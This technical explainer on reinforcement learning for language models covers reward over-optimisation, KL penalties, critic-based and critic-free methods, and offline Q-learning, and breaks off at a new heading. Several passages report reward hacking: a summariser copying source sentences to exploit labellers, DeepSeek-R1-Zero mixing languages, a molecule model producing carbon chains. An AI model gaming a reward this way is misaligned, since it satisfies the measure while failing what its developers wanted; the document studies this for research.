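Text can get worse by the standard the reward was supposed to represent long before it turns to gibberish. Over-optimisation begins when true quality starts to fall while the training reward keeps rising. Measuring true quality with human raters is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead treated the preferences of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on most of those pairs, and optimised a policy against each smaller model while tracking the gold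 model's score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the results. The first is for choosing the best of $n$ samples, and the second is for online reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ how quickly the small model's errors reduce it. Both constants differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model. The true score peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If $a$ were three times $b$, reinforcement learning would reach its best true score at a KL divergence of about 55 nats and lose the entire gain by about 400.

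Simple noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the true score. If the measured score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score would still rise with the measured one, only more slowly. The reward model must err in some other way, for example by becoming less accurate as the policy moves away from familiar text.

Reward models with more parameters or more training data gave better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

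Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty and found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even their runs without a penalty had some restraint. The result is compatible with the GPT-2 experiment, in which the penalty kept the policy from reaching the distances at which text becomes gibberish. Unlike early stopping, the penalty also lets the policy settle, so the result depends less on exactly when training ends.

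The newest measurements, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concern how far a policy can usefully move given the amount of human feedback. Their theory treats the true scores of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that may move by $K$ nats can then raise its average true score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data sets a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of them suit a given prompt, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those. Together the two limits give

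$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When $p = 1$, the most favourable case, 600 comparisons support a move of about 7.1 nats and a gain of 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the figures are 13.3 nats and 5.2σ, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data $M$, they found the highest gold score they could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They did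 not train a policy, and choosing the best of 8,192 responses reaches a KL divergence of only about 8 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so the distances may not carry over directly.

Another remedy is to keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest output. Ziegler and colleagues had people rate new samples throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a policy trained with a fixed reward model about two thirds of the time, but retraining made no clear difference for positive or descriptive text.

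Even then, the policy could exploit the labellers' habits. The summariser copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that many labellers mainly checked whether a summary was copied, as a quick, rough test of accuracy. The scores did not measure what the researchers wanted, even though the text was fluent and the KL penalty was in place.

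### Training without the penalty

Many recipes for reasoning models in 2025 and 2026, including the one for Olmo 3, set β to zero. This is less dangerous with a verifier than it was for GPT-2, because a program that compares the final answer with a known one is as accurate on strange text as on ordinary text. It wouldn't reward a string of adverbs that doesn't contain the answer.

Text is also less likely to degenerate when the reward comes from a verifier rather than a learned reward model. A learned reward model gives nearly every response a different score, so the policy always has some slightly higher-scoring text to move towards. With a verifier, all correct responses get the same score, so a policy that writes only fluent correct answers is already optimal. The starting model's correct answers are mostly fluent, so training mostly reinforces fluent text. GRPO also stops learning from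 a prompt once every response to it is correct.

The penalty discourages new ways of reasoning as well as nonsense. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) tested a compromise that multiplies each token's penalty by a power of the original model's certainty, so the policy can explore more freely where the original model was unsure. The test used models that had learned to add numbers of limited length and then had to add longer ones. The compromise worked better than the standard penalty, but it did not help where the original model was confident and wrong.

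Without a KL penalty, anything the reward doesn't measure can drift. In *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), which trained models to translate with GRPO, responses first became shorter, then tended to lengthen when β, the weight of the KL penalty, was zero. Most of the improvement came before step 400, when responses had not yet grown much, so the extra length did not cause most of it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best-known case of such drift. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct final answers and proper formatting, and it became much better at mathematics. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, often Chinese and English, within a single response. A correct solution in two languages scored as well as one in a single language. DeepSeek had kept a weak KL penalty, but it replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so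 the penalty limited the speed of the drift more than its total extent. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss of accuracy to make the reasoning readable.

Programs can also give high scores to worthless output. In a second experiment, on designing drug-like molecules, Jaques and colleagues used a program to calculate the reward from chemical properties. The model learned to produce long chains of carbon atoms, written "CCCCC…", which got an unrealistically high value on one of those properties. The researchers had to add penalties for sequences that were too short or had too many carbon atoms in a row. Checking an answer against a known one is harder to exploit than calculating a proxy for quality, but the checker still has to reject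 every shortcut the model can find.

### Does fixed data solve the problem?

Offline training on text that people wrote gives some protection against degeneration. Filtered fine-tuning, for example, only raises the probability of texts in the dataset, so it cannot discover a high-scoring string of adverbs. A flawed scorer does less damage because it can only choose among existing texts. The model's output can still be poor if the dataset is poor or the filter keeps the wrong texts.

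The protection weakens once the algorithm relies on estimates for text outside the dataset. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots. The reward combined signs of user enjoyment, such as laughter and longer messages, with a bonus for asking questions. They used Q-learning, in which a critic estimates the future reward of every next word and the policy favours the highest estimate. The dataset contained no evidence about most of the 20,000 possible words in any context, so many of these estimates were guesses.

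Without a KL penalty for diverging from the pretrained model, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used all 30 tokens allowed, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" People who talked with it rated its fluency at 2.36 out of 7. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 3.24, and also replacing the hard maximum with a softer average raised it to 3.73. Restricting the choice to words sampled from the pretrained model, without a penalty, gave the lowest rating, 1.87, because the critic had drifted so far from ordinary language that its estimates were unreliable even for likely words. Compared with the pretrained model, the chatbot trained with the penalty drew more positive reactions from users but no higher ratings for quality.

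Over-optimisation also occurs offline without a critic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO and related methods. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula Gao and colleagues had found for online reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well. Correcting the objective for a bias towards long answers changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse. These methods also lower the probability of the rejected responses, and the dataset does not determine which texts become more likely instead.

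## Does online training need a critic?

Online training can work without a critic, and critic-free methods dominate current practice, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. PPO does use a critic, usually a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number, the value $V$ of the text so far, instead of next-token probabilities. Training this copy takes as much memory as training the policy, so it is worth using only if it makes learning better or faster.

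### Spreading one reward over many tokens

A solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens and get a single score at the end, although only a few of its steps may have decided that score. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated a model's chance of success before and after each step of its solutions, and found that most steps hardly changed it. Working out which steps mattered is called credit assignment. A learner that does it well needs fewer samples, because it doesn't have to average away the noise from steps that made no difference.

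PPO assigns credit with generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for simulated robots. It starts from the change in estimated value that each token brings, plus any immediate reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage of a token is its own δ plus those of all later tokens, with shrinking weights:

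$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount γ reduces the weight of distant rewards, and developers of language models usually set it to 1. λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the advantage depends on the critic. At λ = 0, the advantage is $\delta_t$ alone. If λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the actual reward minus $V(s_t)$.

The table shows an invented four-step solution that earns a reward of 1. To keep the table short, we treat each step as a single action.

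| Step | Value before | Value after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Finds the right substitution | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Copies out the equation | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Solves it | 0.75 | reward of 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With λ = 0, credit goes only to the two steps that raised the chance of success. With λ = 1, the restatement gets 0.75 although it did not change that chance. The λ = 1 estimate is noisy but correct on average. Three quarters of the attempts that start with this restatement fail, and each failure gives it −0.25, so its average advantage is zero.

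A low λ makes advantage estimates less noisy, but it requires an accurate critic. Suppose the critic wrongly assigns a value of 0.5 to the text after the restatement. With λ = 0, the restatement then gets an advantage of +0.25 every time, and more samples don't remove this bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

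With λ = 1, the same error would lower the advantage of every possible second step by 0.25. The probabilities of these steps always sum to one, so an equal shift cancels out of the average gradient. The critic is then only a baseline, and a bad one makes the updates noisier without biasing them.

### How well do critics judge individual steps?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the critic that PPO learned while training DeepSeekMath 7B, a mathematics model. They took the true value of a partial solution to be the success rate of 256 fresh continuations, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about as often as random choice.

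This critic's explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would usually indicate that it was well trained. However, a critic can score well on that measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, even if it ranks steps poorly. Ranking steps requires comparing texts that differ only at the end. The critic's errors were also larger later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised typical openings and generalised poorly to later steps, which vary more.

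VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. It feeds each partial solution back to the policy, samples nine continuations, and uses their average score as the value. A step's advantage is the average after it minus the average before it. The value estimates are unbiased, and between 70% and 90% of them were within 0.05 of the true value.

The extra sampling made each VinePPO iteration take up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7B model and up to five times as long for a 1.1B model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller, because it needed far fewer updates. These results suggest that credit assignment is worthwhile and that PPO's critic did it poorly.

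### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

PPO's critic caused more serious problems when developers began training models on long reasoning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. With standard PPO settings, the model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

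They traced part of this to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give incomplete ones lower scores. When it is used as a critic, its value estimates rise as the text gets longer, so δ tends to be positive whatever the tokens are. More of these positive terms follow early tokens than late ones, so early tokens get higher advantages. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this bias towards early tokens made the responses shorter.

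The usual λ of 0.95 caused another problem. The weight of the final reward falls by 5% for each token further back, so 100 tokens before the end it is about 0.6%. PPO normally uses the same λ to calculate the critic's training targets, so for most of a long response the critic was learning almost entirely from its own later estimates.

Yuan and colleagues changed PPO in two ways. Before PPO starts, they add a step called value pretraining, in which they freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the actual scores. During PPO, they use λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns from the actual score at every position, and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With a context of 8,000 tokens, these changes raised PPO's accuracy on the AIME from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With 16,000 tokens, the modified PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

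They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. The repaired critic was useful as more than a baseline, since removing its influence on credit assignment by raising λ from 0.99 to 1 lowered accuracy by 12.5 points.

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, developed this method further. They made the policy's λ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

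$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

For a response of 10,000 tokens, λ is 0.998. The reward keeps 82% of its weight 100 tokens before the end but still has practically none at the start, so the early tokens depend on the critic. The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME for the same Qwen base model. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
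| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported it | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ values | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |

The critic accounts for only part of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO. VAPO also adds a supervised loss on correct answers, and scored 54 without it. It also samples 16 responses per prompt, as a critic-free method would, and scored 55 when it sampled only one. The results show that a critic can work on long reasoning but fails badly without careful preparation.

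### Using other responses as the baseline

The main critic-free methods are based on REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that multiplies the gradient of a whole response's log-probability by the response's reward minus a baseline. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) describes RLOO, ReMax and GRPO as differing only slightly in how they choose this baseline.

RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, samples $k$ responses to a prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

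$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

Because a response's own score is not in its baseline, the baseline adds no bias. ReMax generates one extra response by taking the most probable token at every step, and uses its score as the baseline, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

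$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If two are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$.

| Method | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 | 0 − 2/7 = −0.29 |
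| GRPO without the division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 | −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 |
| ReMax, if its extra response is wrong | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, if its extra response is correct | 0 | −1 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 8/7, so including a response's own score in the average only makes the update slightly smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation has more effect because it gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be 2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

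If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the only remaining gradient comes from the KL penalty, if there is one. Such groups are common with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 85% of groups. A critic could still provide a signal in such a group, for example if the reasoning in one answer was correct until the last step.

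Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared RLOO with PPO on human preferences. GPT-4 judged how often each method's responses beat reference texts:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
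| Critic as baseline only (λ = 1) | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

A learned baseline did no better here than a running average of all past rewards. The gap between RLOO and PPO probably overstates the harm a critic does. On the Llama dialogues, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO's, so the PPO run may have partly collapsed, as the runs on long reasoning did.

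Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO earned less reward each time they lowered λ, from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and then 0. They argue that a pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so the gradient has little noise and bootstrapping only adds bias. Yuan and colleagues, however, found that PPO did better with λ just below 1 than at 1. Their model's responses were much longer, which makes credit assignment harder, and they had pretrained their critic.

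### The price of leaving the critic out

Critic-free methods usually need several responses to each prompt. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with far more responses per prompt than PPO, because its advantages come entirely from comparing responses. PPO can use the same number of responses to cover more prompts. GRPO also can't calculate any advantages for a group until the slowest response in that group is finished.

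GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If one of the two correct answers in the example contains a wrong turn that the model later corrects, the wrong turn gets the same advantage of 1.73 as the correction, so GRPO makes it more likely. Other samples will tend to cancel this effect, since responses with such a mistake fail more often, but only with enough data. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) considers this a fundamental limitation on long tasks, where GRPO cannot separate critical actions from irrelevant ones. It also observes that critics are heavily biased on the same tasks when rewards are rare.

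### When is a critic worth the extra compute?

The most thorough comparison is by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They ran more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, meaning the number of responses per update. They measured a method by how closely its update points in the direction of the true policy gradient. For a batch of size $B$, the expected cosine of the angle between the two is approximately

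$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the cosine the method would reach with unlimited samples, and ν measures its noise. Bootstrapping from a critic tends to lower ν, but errors in the critic also lower $c$. As an invented example, PPO might have $c = 0.8$ and ν = 1,000, and GRPO might have $c = 1$ and ν = 4,000. With 100 responses per update, PPO's cosine is then 0.24 and GRPO's is 0.16. With 10,000, PPO's is 0.76 and GRPO's is 0.85. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 4,300 responses, because larger batches reduce noise but not bias.

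The training runs largely followed this pattern. On mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied at 1,024 and 4,096. Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent that completes tasks by running commands on a computer. For this agent, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

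On the agent tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours rather than 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO while using 18% to 29% less compute. A critic therefore helped most when responses took a lot of compute to generate and only a few could be used. However, Wei and colleagues gave these critics unusual advantages by pretraining them and giving them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer or the tests that graded the task. The agent results also come from a single training run per setting.

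Critics may become more useful as tasks get longer. In simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues found that GRPO's noise ν rose from 144 to 4,032 in one environment as episodes grew from 5 actions to 200. Several 2026 methods for agents use a critic again. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one response per prompt, so the trainer never waits for a group of responses to finish. It updates the critic more often than the policy and keeps the critic's attention layers frozen. According to *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026), this method's main bottleneck is the critic's poor estimates early in training, which make large-scale value pretraining essential.

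Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, combine a critic with the repeated sampling of VinePPO. Their agents periodically replace their history with a summary, and each summary is a point from which the agent can start again. The critic predicts a value at each of these points. The system then samples extra continuations from the point where one more is likely to reduce the critic's error most, and blends prediction and evidence:

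$$\tilde{V} = \frac{V + n\,\bar{G}}{1 + n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of continuations from that point and $\bar{G}$ is their average estimated return. The prediction and $\bar{G}$ have equal weight with one continuation, and the prediction's weight falls to a tenth with nine.

All three methods in the comparison had the same generation budget per step and used a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters:

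| Test | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (research by searching documents) | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| DeonticBench (applying laws and rules to cases) | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| LocBench (finding the files to change, top five) | 80.5 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

The 90% interval for the gain over GRPO runs from 2.4 to 12.1 points on the first test and from 0.6 to 7.7 on the second. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the gain on DeonticBench was 2.0 points and the interval included zero. VinePPO came last on all three tests, so sampling from every point without a critic was a poor use of a limited budget on these long tasks.

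### Measuring values instead of predicting them

An online learner can leave out the critic because it can sample continuations of a partial text and score them, which gives an unbiased estimate of the value a critic would predict. RLOO and GRPO make this estimate once per prompt, and VinePPO makes it at every step. With plain text, the learner can return to an earlier state just by feeding the model the same tokens again. With an agent, it also has to save and restore the environment, and it can't rewind a conversation with a live user.

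Fresh samples also keep an online critic accurate. *VAPO*, Yuan et al. and Wei et al. all train their critics with λ = 1, on the actual scores of the policy's recent responses. When the policy changes, the next batch shows where the critic is wrong. An offline learner cannot sample another ending for a text in its log, so it must rely on predictions that no new data will correct.

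## Why do critics learned from fixed data diverge?

An offline critic can avoid bootstrapping by learning from the actual scores of the finished texts, as an online critic does with λ = 1. This keeps its estimates for logged texts within a sensible range. Snell and colleagues, who adapted Q-learning to language models, call this single-step reinforcement learning. Its drawback is that the critic estimates how well the behaviour policy would finish a text, and the model in training may be able to finish it better.

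They illustrate this with the task of writing film reviews that are as positive as possible. In their example, good reviews tend to begin "The movie was" and bad ones "The movie wasn't", but the very best begin "The movie wasn't". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that every "was" review scores 0.5, while nine in ten "wasn't" reviews score 0 and the rest score 1. The averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so a single-step critic rates "was" higher. A model that can choose how to continue should begin with "wasn't", because it can then reach a score of 1.

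Q-learning handles this case by assuming that the best token will follow at every later step. It moves its estimate for a logged token $a$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the text with $a$ added and $a'$ ranges over all possible next tokens. This update is the Bellman backup. Since $r$ is usually zero until the text ends, almost every target consists entirely of the critic's own estimate for the next step. Real scores enter only at the last token and travel back one token at a time.

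### When an estimate chases itself

A critic with a single parameter $w$ is enough to show how this can fail. Suppose it values a partial text A at $w$ and the text B that follows it at $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. With a discount of 0.99, the target for A is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. Q-learning treats the target as a fixed number, so with a step size of 0.1 the update is

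$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(1.98w - w) = 1.098\,w$$

The update raises the estimate for A by $0.098w$, but it also raises the target by $0.194w$, because B's value depends on the same parameter. The gap between the estimate and the target therefore grows with every update. After 100 updates, $w$ is about 11,500 times its starting value.

Training on B as well prevents this. The episode ends at B, so its target is 0. Its value changes twice as fast as $w$, which gives

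$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \times 2 \times (0 - 2w) = 0.6\,w$$

One update on A and one on B together multiply $w$ by 0.66. It still shrinks with one update on B for every five on A, but grows with one for every six.

The failure needs approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data together, a combination that researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of them stops the growth:

| Change to the example | Result |
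|---|---|
| None | $w$ grows by 9.8% per update, without limit |
| A and B have separate parameters | A settles at 0.99 times B's value, which may be wrong but stays fixed |
| The target for A is the actual score, 0 | $w$ shrinks by 10% per update |
| Training visits B as often as A, as an on-policy learner would | $w$ shrinks by 34% per pair of updates |

The combination can cause divergence but doesn't always. In this example, a discount below 0.5 would also prevent it. But *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that the risk is serious enough that Q-learning needs several extra tricks to stabilise training. A common one is to calculate the targets with a copy of the critic that changes slowly. Here, that only delays the growth, because $w$ settles at 1.98 times the copy's value while the copy stays fixed, and the target rises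 again when the copy catches up.

### Tokens that nobody wrote

A log of complete texts always contains B, because every logged text continues to its end, but it usually contains only one next token for a given partial text. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) notes that a language model's vocabulary often exceeds 50,000 tokens. As with the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained, the critic has to estimate the values of the other tokens without data on them, and the maximum in the Bellman backup includes all of these estimates. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) named the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

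Even if the guesses are right on average, the maximum is too high, because it tends to pick a token that the critic overrates. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as an upward bias of Q-learning in general. Its size depends on how many tokens compete. If $N$ tokens have the same true value and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average overshoot is at most

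$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

For 50,000 tokens this limit is 4.7σ, and the average overshoot is about 4.2σ. If every token is worth 0.5 and σ is 0.1, the backup uses a value of about 0.92. With only five plausible tokens, the average overshoot would be 1.2σ, and the backup would use 0.62. A real network's errors are not independent, which usually makes the bias smaller, but the calculation shows why it helps to keep implausible tokens out of the maximum.

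The backup then copies the inflated value to the previous token, and later backups carry it further towards the start. An overrated token that never occurs in the log corresponds to B in the example. Its value rises with the values of logged tokens because they share parameters, and it has no update of its own to lower it.

*VerifierQ* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2024) reports this kind of error in a critic for mathematical solutions. In preliminary experiments, the critic could assign a higher value to a step after a change to one critical token made the step wrong.

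An online learner tends to correct such errors because its policy tries the overrated token and gets the real score. Fujimoto and colleagues isolated this effect with simulated robots by training two learners at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same data. Only one learner controlled the robot that collected the data, and the other did much worse. More data of the same kind may not help. Levine and colleagues' tutorial shows an offline critic's performance collapsing during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the collapse, which distinguishes this fault from ordinary overfitting.

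### Two ways to stay close to the log

Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, keeps the maximum but penalises high values for tokens outside the log. For a language model, the extra loss at a partial text with logged next token $a$ can take the form

$$\alpha \left[ \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a) \right]$$

This raises the value of the logged token and lowers the rest. The downward push on each token is proportional to $e^{Q}$, so it is strongest on the token with the highest value. If one token has a value of 12 and 50,000 others have a value of 0, that token receives about 76% of the total push.

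If α, the weight on the extra loss, is too small, the critic still overestimates values. If α is very large, the critic mostly learns which tokens are common in the log, because the extra loss is identical to the supervised fine-tuning loss with the critic's values in place of the model's raw outputs.

Implicit Q-learning, or IQL, by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), never evaluates an unlogged token during training. It replaces the maximum with a separate network $V$, which it fits to the $Q$ values of logged tokens using a lopsided squared error:

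$$L_V = \left|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\right| u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

With τ at 0.9, the error has a weight of 0.9 when $Q$ is above $V$ and 0.1 when it is below. $V$ therefore settles near the top of the logged values, at the expectile that minimises this loss. If a quarter of the logged tokens at some point are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the expectile is 0.25 (the plain average) at τ = 0.5, 0.75 at τ = 0.9, and 0.97 at τ = 0.99. $Q$ then learns from $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains only values that the log supports.

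In text, however, each prefix usually has only one logged next token to take an expectile over. IQL can therefore identify a better token only if the network generalises between similar passages, though these are all passages that people or models actually wrote.

### ILQL step by step

Snell and colleagues combined these ideas in implicit language Q-learning, or ILQL, which they applied to the small version of GPT-2. They first fine-tuned one copy of the model on the whole log to imitate the behaviour policy. They then added outputs to a second copy to predict $Q$ and $V$ at every token, and trained it with IQL's two losses. The model processes a whole text in one pass, so it can perform the backups for all tokens at once. To further limit overestimation, the second copy has two separate $Q$ outputs, and training uses the lower of the two values from a third, slowly changing copy.

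ILQL doesn't train a new policy. To write text, it adds each token's advantage to the log-probability from the imitation model:

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \pi_b(a \mid s) + k\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big) + \text{constant}$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the imitation model and $k$ sets how strongly the critic steers it. This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, with $k$ in place of 1/β and the imitation model as the reference.

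This step requires a value for every token the model might write, including tokens that are not in the logged data. IQL's losses do not constrain the values of those unlogged tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million becomes as likely as an almost certain one if $k$ times its advantage is higher by 14. ILQL therefore adds CQL's penalty with a small weight, α. Snell and colleagues found that almost any α below 1 works, whereas generating from the penalised values without the imitation model required careful tuning.

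They tested ILQL on Visual Dialogue, a dataset of conversations in which one speaker asks questions about a picture that only the other can see. The model asks the questions and receives a reward of −1 for every turn until a separate network can identify the picture from the conversation. In a harder version, it also receives −2 whenever the other speaker answers "yes" or "no". Many questions in the dataset have such answers, so a model that imitates them scores badly. The table gives each method's best score in this version and the standard deviation of its scores across hyperparameters (settings chosen before training).

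| Method | Best score | Spread over hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
| Single-step critic, no bootstrapping | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| ILQL's critic, separate policy trained by advantage weighting | −5.96 | 2.82 |
| CQL | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty, adapted from Jaques and colleagues | −10.05 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuning on the whole log | −10.85 | not given |

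The usual way to turn an IQL critic into a policy is advantage weighting, which fine-tunes a model on logged data and multiplies each token's loss by $e^{k(Q-V)}$. If the exponent ranges from 0 to 5, the weights range from 1 to about 148, so a few tokens dominate each update. Snell and colleagues think this is why the method's results varied so much.

The single-step critic achieved most of ILQL's gain over filtered fine-tuning, and it was the least sensitive to its settings. ILQL's lead of 0.34 is also small given the margins of error of 0.13 and 0.14 on the two scores. The lead grew to 1.06 in a still harder version that also penalised replies such as "I can't tell". With the original reward, for which the log was already nearly ideal, all the methods compared scored between −5.07 and −5.25, and ILQL was not the best. Bootstrapping seems worthwhile mainly when the log is poor for the task.

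Noisy scores may be another case. Snell and colleagues also trained models to write Reddit comments that would get more upvotes than downvotes, using the real votes as rewards. On a scale from 0 to 10, ILQL scored 9.83 and the single-step critic 6.23, although the comments were judged by a network that predicts votes rather than by readers. ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised methods, and it needs two models in memory to generate text.

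### Values as probabilities

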